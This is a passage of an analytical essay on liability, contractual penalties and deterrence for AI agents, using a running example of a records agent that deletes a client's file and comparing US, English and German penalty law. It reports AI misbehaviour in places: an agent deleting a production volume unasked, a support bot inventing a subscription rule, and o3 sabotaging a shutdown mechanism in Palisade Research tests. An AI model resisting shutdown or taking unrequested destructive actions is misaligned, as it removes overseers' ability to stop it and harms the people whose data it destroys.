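*Deterrence and Damages*, a law review article, objects that the multiplier is "almost never necessary", partly because a company that behaves better usually also becomes less likely to be punished. In the running example, a vendor without the safeguard faces an average bill of $20,000 a year under negligence if clients prove half their cases. With the safeguard it is not negligent and owes nothing, so the safeguard saves exactly what it costs. An award only slightly above $2 million would make the safeguard worth buying. The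 objection is a good one for negligence, as long as judges can recognise a careful vendor, but it is weaker for strict liability, where the careful vendor still pays.

A multiplier also gives the vendor more reason to hide evidence. If the vendor stops keeping logs and this cuts the client's chance of proof from a half to a quarter, the safeguard saves the vendor only $15,000 even with a $4 million award, so the vendor drops the safeguard again. It therefore seems better to make proof easier first, as the EU's presumptions do, and to raise awards only to offset whatever difficulty of proof remains.

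Ordinary liability already gives companies some reason to keep quiet about failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, warns that insurers and their customers sometimes find lawyers more useful than safety engineers and bury investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It cites cyber insurance as an example. But liability can also encourage people to study what went wrong. In the mid-1980s, American anesthesiologists, who were paying very high malpractice premiums, began to study closed claims files that insurers had kept in one place and let them read. They learned that many of the worst injuries came from breathing problems that better monitoring would have caught, and their profession made such monitoring standard. AI companies have no similar collection of files yet, so *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends a government database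 with anonymous reporting.

### Who should bear the loss?

If one precaution is enough, the law should put the loss on whoever can take that precaution most cheaply. Suppose the vendor can add its safeguard for $20,000, while the parcel company would have to spend $35,000 on hourly backups to get the same protection. The vendor would install the safeguard if it were liable. If the parcel company were liable instead, it would do nothing, because the backups cost more than the $30,000 they would save, and the client's records would be less safe.

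*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic studies of AI in general tend to identify the developer as the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost. That is plausible for a flaw the developer can fix once for every customer, but much less plausible when a customer leaves a password in a readable file, as PocketOS did.

Shavell warns that looking for the one party who can prevent an accident most cheaply can mislead, since in most accidents both sides should take precautions. Suppose the parcel company can give the agent a password with narrower access for $3,000 a year, and that this works best together with the vendor's safeguard.

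| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of a deletion | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 2% | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Parcel company only | $3,000 | 1.5% | $30,000 | $33,000 |
| Vendor only | $20,000 | 0.5% | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Both | $23,000 | 0.1% | $2,000 | $25,000 |

The vendor and the parcel company should both take care, but making each strictly liable for half the loss doesn't give both enough reason to. With $1 million at stake, the vendor saves at most $15,000 a year by installing its $20,000 safeguard, so only the parcel company acts. Making the vendor pay for the whole loss also fails, because the parcel company then has no reason to bother with the password.

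Negligence does better here. If the parcel company has been careful and the vendor has not, the vendor owes the full $2 million, or $30,000 a year on average, so it prefers to spend $20,000 on precautions. The parcel company faces the same kind of threat, so it limits what the password can access. Shavell gives this as a general result in his survey for injurers who act independently. However, the client bears the risk that remains when both companies are careful, which averages $2,000 a year. A law could avoid that by making both companies strictly liable to the client and letting a careful company recover everything from a careless one. The companies, not the client, would then have to prove which of them was careless.

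*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly concludes that any party the law doesn't hold liable will invest too little in safety. It criticizes the fact that the person who approves an agent's last step may be liable while the designer of the memory system that caused the error is not.

Model providers have a further reason to spend too little on safety, because the work benefits all their customers and providers may not recover the full benefit in fees. Suppose a provider could make its model less prone to deletions for $60,000 a year, and this would save ten vendors $10,000 each. The work is worth doing, but if the provider can recover only half of the $100,000 benefit in higher fees, it loses $10,000. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses this problem with a mathematical model of one provider and several competing deployers, who bear the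 cost of accidents and bargain with the provider over fees. Tsoy finds that the provider may underinvest, while the deployers generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, since a deployer with fewer accidents takes business from its rivals. Making the provider liable changes these results little, because the two sides still negotiate the fee. The analysis uses no data and leaves out catastrophes, so it shows how underinvestment could arise but not how large it is.

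### Can a contract correct a bad rule?

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining is easy, people will reach an efficient arrangement whichever of them the law makes liable. The safeguard costs the capped vendor $20,000 and saves it $900, for example, so the vendor would want at least $19,100 to install it. The parcel company bears the other $1.94 million of each loss, so the safeguard would save it $29,100. If it pays the vendor an extra $25,000 a year for the safeguard, both are better off and the cap has not reduced safety.

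This works only if the parcel company knows the risk. If it thinks deletions are a quarter as likely as they are, it values the safeguard at about $7,300 and refuses to pay for it. Shavell finds that buyers who underestimate a danger likewise think a strong warranty is overpriced and choose a weak one. Herbosch thinks AI makes this problem worse, because a developer that can't fully predict its own system can't properly inform buyers about its risks. He also notes that experiments have not supported Coase's theory well.

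The parties must also be able to check that they got what they paid for. It is easy to verify a 48-hour delay but hard to verify that each update was tested thoroughly. The negotiation has to seem worth the trouble, too, and many vendors will just send their standard terms for a contract worth $60,000 a year.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a model's developer and its deployer, both usually corporations, are well placed to settle by contract how they share the risk. This is reasonable when the two companies have to pay for a loss, but it doesn't help when they don't. If the economic loss rule defeats the client's claims and the client's contract gives it nothing, a deletion costs the vendor and the parcel company nothing. The safeguard would cost them $20,000 and save them $0, so no agreement between the two will include it, however well informed they are.

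The client would pay for the safeguard, since it would save the client $30,000 a year. The client could ask for the safeguard when it renews its contract with the parcel company, if it knows that an agent handles its records. A third party such as Hugging Face has no contract to renew, so contracts are least able to correct a bad rule when the victim is a third party.

### Does liability change behaviour in practice?

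Medicine offers the best evidence, because American states have changed their malpractice laws at different times and researchers can compare them. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) studied five states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2006. Compared with hospitals in other states, hospitals in these five gradually had more mishaps that good care should prevent, as the accident model predicts when L falls.

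Other studies found that weaker liability saved money without visibly harming patients. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) found that hospital spending on elderly Americans with serious heart disease fell by 5% to 9% in states that directly limited liability, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used the fact that active-duty members of the US military cannot sue over negligent treatment at military hospitals, although their families can. It found that immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

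These results conflict less than they seem to, because each study measured different things, and fear of lawsuits can make a hospital more careful about infections while also making it order pointless scans. There is strong evidence that liability changes what doctors do, but weaker evidence that it makes patients safer, partly because insurers pay most of the damages and seldom charge a careless doctor much more than a careful one.

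How the law divides liability seems to matter too. *First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2008) examined American births from 1989 to 2001. Caps on damages led to more complications in labour, but limits on joint and several liability led to fewer, perhaps because doctors could no longer count on a hospital to pay for their mistakes. This suggests that joint and several liability may protect the parcel company's client but make the company with less money less careful, if it expects the richer one to pay.

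A 1994 law on small aircraft provides an unusually clean test of how liability for consumer products affects safety. It ended the manufacturer's liability for most accidents once an aircraft reached 18 years of age. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) compared aircraft on either side of that age and found that the chance of an accident fell by about 13.6% when liability ended. Owners retired old planes and flew less at night, and pilots took more precautions. Pilots could do much more to prevent accidents than the manufacturer, which had built the plane long before. An agent's vendor is different because it can update its product every week. The comparison fits the deployer better, since a company that expects its vendor to pay for any deletion may well grow careless with passwords and backups.

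Data security is the closest field to AI agents, and Ryan Calo pointed to it when he defended negligence law to Axios. The best-known measurement, however, is of state laws that require companies to tell people when their data has leaked. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared states from 2002 to 2009 and found that these laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6.1%. Only part of that reduction can be due to liability, because disclosure not only makes lawsuits possible but also embarrasses companies and lets customers protect themselves. Romanosky later estimated that a typical cyber incident cost a company less than $200,000, or 0.4% of its yearly revenue, which is low enough that many companies could reasonably do very little to prevent one.

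### Over-caution and withdrawal

Companies can also respond to liability by withdrawing a useful product. In the early 1980s three American companies made the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Lawsuits alleging brain damage rose from a total of nine between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, as the US Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Two of the companies left the market, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured children without proof of fault.

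A case from medical implants is closer to a model provider's position. Around 1990, jaw implants made by a small company, Vitek, began to fail. Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued the chemical company DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent a great deal on lawyers, and several large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found that patents for new implants then fell by roughly a third compared with other medical devices, while the suppliers' own patenting hardly changed. A model provider that feared lawsuits over every customer's product might refuse to serve builders of medical or financial agents, and the builders and their customers would suffer more than the provider.

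Teflon was not defective, but a model that deletes files without being asked arguably is. DuPont's experience is a good reason to let the maker of a sound component out of a lawsuit early, but not to exempt providers altogether.

Withdrawing the agent is sometimes the right result. It would be if the agent saved the parcel company only $85,000 a year in wages. If the agent saves $95,000, the company gains $5,000 after the vendor's fee, the safeguard and the remaining risk, and should keep it. Over-deterrence begins when L exceeds the harm. If L is $4 million and every case is proved, the cheapest option in the first table costs $39,000, so the company gives up an agent that was worth having.

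Mistakes by judges can also make companies too cautious. A company that can't be sure a court will recognise its care may take more care than it should. With an agent, this could mean asking a person to approve every trivial step. People who have to approve 200 steps a day soon stop reading them, so the extra approvals might even make the agent more dangerous.

If the courts demand far too much, a company may openly ignore them. Suppose judges required the parcel company to pay for both the safeguard and the reviewer. Complying would cost $35,000 a year, while buying only the safeguard and paying for the occasional deletion would cost $30,000, so the company would choose to be negligent. Fines have a milder version of the same problem. In Tsoy's model, they raise spending on safety but also cut profits and may slow the adoption of AI.

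### What AI companies have done so far

Nobody seems to have measured whether liability makes AI companies more careful, and the published cases are better evidence of the effect of publicity. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes several. In 2021 Amazon's voice assistant Alexa told a child to touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug, and Amazon quickly changed the software after the news spread. In 2023 a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a $70,000 car for $1, and the chatbot soon went offline. In April 2025 a customer service bot at Cursor invented a rule that each subscription covered only one device. Many developers cancelled, and the company apologised, paid refunds and promised to label AI replies.

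No court had ordered any of this. In Shavell's model, liability is least needed when customers can see a failure and leave, as they could here. Railway also extended its 48-hour delay without a judgment against it, after PocketOS's founder complained in public. Publicity works less well for failures that customers never hear about or that hurt only outsiders.

Lawsuits have probably had some effect. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots, after several families had sued it. But regulators and senators were also pressing the company, so it is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) is more pessimistic about the early cases and says companies tend to respond with minimal or even counterproductive changes. Its main example is that Meta loosened its rules on romantic role-play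 after families had sued Character.AI. This is weak evidence against deterrence, because it shows at most that a lawsuit against one company did not deter another.

Until recently, American courts also gave companies little reason to fear liability. Haykel notes that makers of self-driving technology escaped liability in most cases before August 2025, when a jury for the first time found Tesla partly liable for a crash involving its Autopilot system. A company that has never seen a competitor pay damages will reasonably set L close to zero.

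The EU's product liability directive could soon make it possible to test whether liability makes agents safer, because it lets consumers, but not businesses, claim compensation for lost data. If liability makes companies more careful, those that sell similar agents to both groups should add safeguards to the consumer version first. Researchers could check this by giving both versions the same tasks and counting unrequested deletions. The comparison wouldn't work for vendors that sell everyone the same product.

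## How large a contractual penalty will a court enforce?

The parcel company and the vendor can agree in advance on what the vendor will owe for a deletion, rather than leave the amount to a court. If the sum is large enough, the vendor will find the safeguard worth buying, even if its other terms cap what it owes. But courts refuse to enforce some of these sums, and the limit varies widely between countries.

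### How a contract can put a price on failure

The mildest tool is a service credit, a discount on the next bill when the service falls short. The parcel company pays the vendor $5,000 a month. If a deletion cost the vendor one month's fee, the $20,000 safeguard would save the vendor $75 a year on average. Withholding a full year's fees would raise the saving to $900.

Termination takes away the vendor's future profits. If the vendor makes $20,000 a year from the contract and expects to keep it for five more years, losing the customer costs it $100,000, and the safeguard saves it $1,500 a year. The threat is much stronger if other customers would hear about the deletion and leave too.

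Under payment by result, the company pays for each task the agent completes correctly, such as merging two duplicate files. The vendor still can't lose more than its fee, so its incentive remains small compared with a $2 million loss. Under suspension, the company instead cuts off the agent's access after an unrequested deletion until the vendor has found the cause. This won't recover the lost file, but it may prevent the agent from deleting another client's file.

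Only liquidated damages, a sum fixed in advance as payable on breach, can be much larger than the fee. The safeguard is worth its cost to the vendor once the vendor expects to owe about $1.33 million for each deletion. If the parcel company can prove only half of all deletions, the sum has to be about $2.67 million, which is more than the company loses from a deletion.

### A sample clause

Suppose the client's file contains 10,000 records, so that each is worth $200. A clause could read:

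> The Vendor shall pay the Customer $200 for each Client Record that the Agent erases, overwrites or makes unreadable without a Deletion Order, unless the Vendor restores the record within 24 hours. A Deletion Order is a written instruction, from a person named in Schedule 1, that identifies the records. The Customer shall identify missing records by comparing each night's index with the previous night's. The Vendor shall log every command the Agent sends. If the Vendor cannot produce the log within ten days, the parties shall treat the Agent as having erased the missing records. The liability cap in this contract does not apply to any loss from an unrequested deletion, whether or not this clause is enforceable.

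The forbidden act needs the most careful definition. "Deletes data" would be too narrow, because an agent can also ruin a file by overwriting it, and too broad, because the agent's job includes deleting duplicates. The clause therefore depends on whether a named person ordered the deletion. An employee's instruction to "clear out the old files" would not be enough, because it doesn't identify any records, so the vendor would have to make its agent ask which ones to delete.

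The nightly index shows what is missing, and the log shows whether the agent removed it. Without the sentence about missing logs, a vendor could improve its position by recording less. The parcel company still has to keep the index, and the vendor will want an exception for files the company's own staff erased.

A flat $2 million penalty would be simpler than a price per record, but harder to defend in court if the agent had erased only three invoices. The 24-hour limit can also make the penalty too large for the harm. PocketOS got its data back after a weekend, so under this clause its vendor would have owed the full price for a temporary loss. A lower daily rate for recovered records would fit the harm better.

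The last sentence of the clause matters if the vendor persuades a court that the sum is excessive. That might happen if, for example, the parcel company asks for $400 a record, so that the vendor promises $4 million for a failure that costs $2 million.

### The American test

American courts compare the agreed sum with the loss. Under section 356 of the American Law Institute's *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts*, an influential summary of the law, the parties may fix damages only at an amount that is reasonable given the anticipated or actual loss and how hard that loss is to prove. An unreasonably large sum is a penalty and is unenforceable. For sales of goods, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-718* has a similar test, which also considers whether the buyer could feasibly get an adequate remedy another way.

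A court would probably not enforce the $4 million promise, because it is twice the loss and the parties knew roughly what the file was worth. The parcel company could argue that it can prove only half of all deletions, so collecting $4 million for each proven one would, on average, cover its $2 million loss. That is reasonable economically, but the Restatement refers to difficulties in proving the *loss*, which most naturally means how much the file was worth, not whether the vendor's agent erased it.

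If a court won't enforce the clause, the company can still claim ordinary damages, but it must prove its loss, and any general liability cap may apply. Without the last sentence of the sample clause, the cap would limit the company to $60,000. A company that asks for $4 million could therefore lose most of the $2 million that a court would have allowed.

The company has two better options. The first is to justify a larger sum by the anticipated loss, which the test allows for as well as the actual loss. If both sides honestly estimated at the start that a deletion might cost $1 million to $5 million, a sum of $4 million might be reasonable even though the loss turned out smaller. They should write that estimate down. California's Civil Code also helps a little, because it requires the party challenging such a clause in a business contract to show that it was unreasonable when signed. The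 second option is to keep the sum at $2 million and make failures easier to prove, as the sample clause does with its rule on missing logs.

### The English test

English courts used to ask mainly whether the sum was a genuine estimate of the loss. The UK Supreme Court replaced that test in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), which also decided *ParkingEye v Beavis*. A clause is now a penalty if the burden it imposes on the party in breach is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest of the innocent party", as quoted by the law firm CMS.

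Barry Beavis overstayed a two-hour limit at a retail car park in Chelmsford and challenged the £85 charge as disproportionate, according to New Law Journal's *Bad news on parking from Supreme Court* (2015). ParkingEye, which ran the car park, lost little or nothing when one driver overstayed. The Supreme Court still upheld the charge because ParkingEye had an interest in managing the spaces and in earning the income that paid for the scheme.

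In the other case, Talal El Makdessi had sold control of an advertising group and promised not to compete with it. Under the contract, if he broke this promise, he would lose the unpaid part of the price and have to sell his remaining shares cheaply. The judges upheld these terms too. Gowling WLG's *Supreme Court judgment in ParkingEye Ltd v Beavis* explains that they regarded the terms as part of the price for a business whose value depended heavily on goodwill.

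The UK Supreme Court's leading judgment draws on a 1915 case in which Dunlop charged a dealer £5 for every tyre sold below list price. Dunlop lost nothing directly on such a sale, but was concerned that undercutting would disrupt its whole dealer network. The court also said that a clause is not penal merely because it is meant to deter. But a wish to punish is not a legitimate interest, according to the *Summary of Supreme Court Judgment* (2015) by Gough Square Chambers, whose barristers represented ParkingEye.

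To defend the $4 million, the parcel company would need an interest larger than one client's loss. If it has 200 clients, it could argue that a single deletion might drive many of them away, as one discounted tyre threatened Dunlop's network. It could also argue that it wanted a sum large enough to make the vendor keep its safeguard in place. If lawyers on both sides negotiated the figure, a court would probably enforce it, since twice the loss is hardly out of all proportion to those interests. The argument is much weaker if the company has only one client and doubled the figure to frighten the vendor.

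A recent loan case suggests that judges will tolerate fairly harsh terms. The lender charged interest at 1% a month, rising to 4% if the borrower defaulted, according to CMS's *Court of Appeal puts default interest rate clause to the test* (2024). The trial judge first held that the higher rate was a penalty, but the Court of Appeal told him to reconsider. He then upheld the rate, and the Court of Appeal agreed in July 2026, as reported in Fountain Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal upholds decision on the enforceability* (2026).

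If the $4 million did fail, an English court would enforce none of it, rather than reduce it to $2 million, and the company would have only its ordinary claim for damages. Calling the payment something else doesn't avoid the rule, because judges look at the substance. A deposit that the vendor forfeits on breach can be a penalty, and Sprintlaw's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Makdessi; ParkingEye Ltd v Beavis* warns that service credits and the consequences of termination also need a commercial reason.

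The penalty rule covers only payments for breaking a contract. If the vendor promises not to delete records and must pay $4 million if it deletes any, a court can review the sum. If the vendor makes no such promise but agrees to pay $4 million whenever a file disappears, the payment is what English lawyers call a conditional primary obligation, and the rule doesn't apply. But without a broken promise, the parcel company may have no ordinary claim besides the agreed payment. A judge might also decide that the vendor had in substance promised not to delete anything, in which case the rule would apply.

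### German commercial law

German law is more willing to hold businesses to what they promised. A court can normally reduce a disproportionate penalty under section 343 of the Civil Code, but section 348 of the Commercial Code rules this out for penalties that a merchant promised in the course of business. According to *Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026), the only remaining limit on a penalty negotiated between two merchants is the general duty of good faith. The vendor would therefore probably owe the full $4 million. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2008 that if such a penalty is grossly excessive, a judge should reduce it to the most that good faith allows, not strike it out. A German penalty is also normally payable only if the party that broke the contract was at fault, so the parcel company should negotiate wording that makes the vendor liable for the sum even if it was careful.

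Courts test standard terms much more strictly. The same court has struck down penalties in standard construction contracts that could exceed 5% of the contract price. That limit would not apply directly to software, but 5% of the vendor's yearly fee is only $3,000, so a court would probably strike down a $4 million penalty in the parcel company's standard purchasing terms. The test protects only the party that received the terms, so a vendor that advertised the $4 million promise in its own standard terms could not use the test to avoid paying.

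| Law that governs the contract | Is the $4 million promise enforceable? | If not |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Probably not, unless the parties reasonably anticipated a loss near that size | Ordinary damages |
| England | Probably, if the customer has a wider interest to protect | Ordinary damages |
| Germany, negotiated | Probably, subject to good faith | The sum reduced to the most that good faith allows |
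| Germany, customer's standard terms | Probably not | Ordinary damages |

### Can a large pledge vouch for human oversight?

A vendor might volunteer to pay a large penalty for failures to show that it takes care. For example, the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to override a high-risk system, but a customer can't easily tell whether the vendor's supervisors still have the skill to catch the system's mistakes. A vendor with capable supervisors will have fewer failures to pay for, so the same pledge costs it less than it would cost other vendors. Bauer argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) that if the pledge is large enough, only the capable vendor will want to make it. Customers can then tell the two kinds of vendor apart, which economists call separation.

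Bauer's model sets three bounds on the pledge. Let v be the customer's loss, θ the chance that the customer can prove a failure that has happened, and m the largest multiple of the loss that courts will enforce. The pledge must be:

- at least v/θ, so that it covers the customer's loss on average;
- at most mv, so that a court will enforce it;
- at most the capital that the customer could actually reach.

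With v = $2 million and θ = 0.5, the pledge must be at least $4 million, because the customer collects only half the time. The chance of a deletion doesn't affect this minimum. At 2% a year, the expected loss is $40,000, and the expected payment is 2% × 0.5 × $4 million, also $40,000. With the safeguard, both fall to $10,000. (The same formula appears in the argument for multiplying court awards, but Bauer uses it to compensate the customer, not to deter the vendor.)

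So the pledge can work only if courts enforce a penalty of at least twice the loss and at least $4 million can be collected from the vendor. If the vendor has only $3 million, no country's penalty rule can help, but better evidence that raises θ to 0.8 can, because it lowers the minimum penalty to $2.5 million.

θ may be lower if the customer checks the vendor's work with a reviewer built on the same underlying model, because the reviewer may miss the same mistakes. If an independent reviewer could prove 80% of failures, but one that shares the model misses three-eighths of those, θ falls from 0.8 to 0.5. This concern applies to work that needs judgment, such as legal advice. It largely disappears when a mechanical check can find the failure, as when a nightly index shows which records are gone, and Bauer excludes such failures.

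### A circular problem for the courts

In England, m depends on the customer's legitimate interest, and Bauer supposes that courts might accept an interest in keeping human oversight effective. But he assumes that a court will recognize such an interest only where pledges actually separate capable vendors from the rest. Pledges can do that only if courts enforce large ones, so the size courts allow depends on the size people expect them to allow.

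His figures for England show how either outcome could arise. If companies expect courts to enforce three times the loss, pledges work in about 97% of the cases he considers. Courts then usually find an interest to protect, and the expected multiple rises to 3.9. If companies expect only 1.5 times the loss, pledges work in about 1% of cases, and the expected multiple drops to 1.03. The tipping point is 1.77 times the loss.

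| Jurisdiction | Where the multiple can settle | Tipping point | Largest enforceable pledge for a $2 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | None | $2 million |
| Austria | 1 | None | $2 million |
| England and Wales | 1 or 4 | 1.77 | $2 million or $8 million |
| India | 1 or 4 | 1.77 | $2 million or $8 million |
| Germany, negotiated | 1 or 25 | 1.53 | $2 million or $50 million |

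The $4 million pledge therefore fails in the United States and Austria, and works elsewhere only if expectations settle at the higher multiple. A shortage of capital can lower those expectations. If vendors typically have less than 1.77 times the customer's loss available, pledges under English law stop working, courts see nothing to protect, and the multiple falls to 1. It can stay there even after vendors have enough capital again, though a brief enough shortage has no lasting effect.

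Bauer applies this to insurers' decisions since January 2026 to exclude generative AI from some policies. He looks at 24 combinations of six kinds of professional work and four jurisdictions, leaving out India. If insurance pays, a pledge can work in 12 of them. If insurance doesn't pay and vendors' own capital is only 15% of the insured amount, a pledge can work in four.

Bauer calibrated these results with inputs he chose from legal sources and earlier papers, not with measurements from contracts or court decisions. He says he knows of no court that has recognised the interest he assumes. A computer has checked part of the mathematics, but the legal assumptions remain doubtful. Bauer declares that he runs a compliance advisory firm and sells a book that draws on this work.

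The English multiple of 4 is a particularly weak input. m is supposed to measure the penalty as a multiple of the lender's loss, but the 4 comes from the loan case, where the default interest rate was four times the normal rate. The Indian figure is the English one reused, and the German figure is the top of a range of 3 to 25 that Bauer reports in his earlier paper. The table is more useful for comparing countries than for the exact sums.

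Bauer also assumes that the customer can't affect the chance of a failure, but in the running example the parcel company controls the agent's password. If a deletion is certain to be proved, the vendor pays the company $4 million, and the company pays its client $2 million and keeps the rest. The company would then have little reason to restrict the password and, at worst, a reason to let the agent find a powerful one. The economists Kenneth Clarkson, Roger Miller and Timothy Muris defended the penalty rule on similar grounds in 1978, arguing that excessive sums tempt people to provoke a breach. Paying anything above the actual loss into a fund for better safeguards would remove the temptation without weakening the vendor's incentive.

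The penalty rule may also matter less than Bauer's table suggests. Bauer shows that if the parties can avoid the rule by rewriting the pledge as a primary obligation, the rule can never cost them more than the rewriting. If lawyers would charge $30,000 to rewrite the pledge, the rule can cost the parties at most $30,000.

### Conduct that nobody wrote into the contract

Even a penalty that every court would enforce applies only to the conduct the clause describes. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why contracts are always incomplete. People can't foresee every situation, and writing terms for the ones they do foresee takes time and money. Some conduct also can't be described clearly or proved to a court at a reasonable cost.

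The sample clause covers a record that the agent erases, overwrites or makes unreadable. It does not cover an agent that emails the client's bills to a competitor, or one that changes 400 delivery addresses and leaves every record readable. In *Agents of Chaos*, one agent disabled an email program, and few lawyers would have thought to set a penalty for that.

Courts can fill some of these gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room and doesn't mention the vase standing in the way. The worker walks around the vase, because everyone understands that the contract doesn't permit breaking it. A judge could similarly find that the vendor's contract implies a duty to take reasonable care with the client's data. But if the vendor broke that duty, the judge would award the ordinary damages the parcel company had proved, not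 a fixed sum. The general cap would also apply again, unless the contract lifted it for such losses.

Adding more acts to the list helps only if someone can detect them. A ban on deleting records is easy to check against an index, but a duty to "use good judgment" is hard to check, and attaching a $4 million payment to it would mostly produce lawsuits about what good judgment means.

A large penalty on the measurable part of a job can also make the rest of the work worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on teachers, who may neglect creative problem-solving if their pay depends on test scores. A vendor that owes $4 million for a deletion and nothing for a wrong invoice will put its engineers to work on preventing deletions. It may even build an agent that refuses to delete anything, including personal data that the law requires the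 parcel company to erase. Payment by result has the opposite fault. If the vendor earns money for each merged file, its agent may merge files that are not duplicates.

Holmström and Milgrom propose weakening the incentive on easily measured work when other important work is hard to measure. This gives the parcel company a reason to prefer a $2 million penalty to a $4 million one, even where a court would enforce either. The company could combine the smaller penalty with a general duty of care and the right to suspend the agent immediately if it does something unexpected. It could also renegotiate the list of acts that carry a penalty every few months, or after any serious incident elsewhere. The vendor may want a higher fee each time the list grows, and the revised clause won't cover the deletion that prompted the change.

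## Can a penalty deter the agent itself?

Companies pay the damages and contractual penalties, which change an AI agent's behavior only if someone at the company changes the agent. Some legal scholars ask whether the law could also penalize the agent directly, as it can fine or jail an employee.

### Why an agent may not care about a fine

Fines and prison deter people because people value their money and freedom. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that AI agents do not value either by default. Bonuses, fines and the threat of a bad reputation all rely on self-interest, which an agent may not have. Kolt cites Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". A fine can deter a corporation because its owners and managers lose money when it pays, but an AI agent contains no people who would lose money.

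Kolt thinks that giving an agent the self-interest it lacks could backfire. If the vendor trained the records agent to care about its own account balance, the parcel company could fine it for each deletion. But a storage company could then offer the agent a commission for signing a three-year contract, and the agent would have a reason to accept even though the parcel company wanted one year. Kolt quotes Matthew Oliver's observation that this would create the very conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve.

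Making agents value their freedom could be worse, because it would give them a reason to resist being switched off, which is one of the main ways to stop them. Some models have resisted without anyone designing them to. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risky AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial experiments. Models that already resisted did so more often when told that the computer held the only copy of the model and that the model would never run again. This may be a side effect of training models to finish their tasks, but it is a good reason not to strengthen the tendency on purpose.

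Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem. Human agents often do harm because they are disloyal, but AI agents often do it because they are bad at an unfamiliar task. The PocketOS agent deleted the volume while trying to fix a login problem. It had nothing to gain from the deletion, so the threat of a fine could have helped only by making it check first. That has some value, since the threat of damages also makes careless people slow down, but a company can usually get the same result more directly by requiring the check.

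### The reply that agents need resources

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that an agent can respond to a fine without caring about money for its own sake. An agent pursues a goal, and if one route is blocked or expensive, it tries another. Almost any goal requires money, permissions and computing power. A fine takes some of these away, so a competent agent that can foresee the fine has a reason to choose a lawful route, even if it isn't conscious and feels no fear.

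They also think that penalties on people will not be enough. If a Walmart employee went on a killing spree, it would be perverse if the law could punish only Walmart, because the employee knew the plan and could have prevented the deaths by not carrying it out. They expect that the people behind an AI agent will likewise be unable to predict or watch everything it does, since people use agents so that they don't have to.

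The reply works best for an agent that runs for a long time and manages its own budget. An agent that merges duplicate files this afternoon and then stops has no use for a budget next month. An agent with a long-running goal is usually pursuing it for someone else, so taking away its resources also hurts whoever gave it the job.

A penalty also has to reach the right agent. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always takes the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If the twins are happy as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's wrongs while Betty carries on. Copies of an AI agent could behave in either way. An agent may create 17 copies of itself, use models from three companies, and delete all the copies an hour later, which leaves a court with nothing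 obvious to fine.

### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues therefore propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AIs run. It would work as follows:

1. A person or business forms the A-corp and puts money into it. A public register records the owner, an identification number and the digital keys for checking the A-corp's signature.
2. The owner gives a master key to a managing AI. Any AI that holds this key can spend the A-corp's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits.
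3. The manager issues limited keys, called tokens, to other AIs. One token might let an AI read network settings without changing them, and another might allow purchases up to $100.
4. A bank or seller checks the token against the register before dealing with the agent. An order above the agent's limit fails, like a card payment above the cardholder's limit.
5. Everything an AI does with a valid key counts as the A-corp's act. The A-corp cannot argue that a subordinate AI exceeded its authority.
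6. A victim sues the A-corp in its own name. If the victim wins, the A-corp pays from its assets, and the owners can lose what they invested. They may owe more if they ordered the wrong, used the company to hide fraud, mixed its money with their own or left it with too little.

The managing AI would need the A-corp's money to reach its goals, so it would have reason to avoid lawsuits. It would also have reason to give broad powers only to AIs that share those goals, since others might spend the money on something else. Managers will sometimes misjudge this, but Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to go broke and disappear, and the survivors to behave like single, coherent agents that respond to the law.

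This kind of selection can harm people, because an A-corp may go broke only after it has lost somebody's records. The incentive can also be too weak, as under a liability cap, because an A-corp can lose only the money it has. If the parcel company puts $300,000 into an A-corp that runs the records agent, the $20,000 safeguard would save the A-corp at most $4,500 a year on average, so even a rational manager would leave it out.

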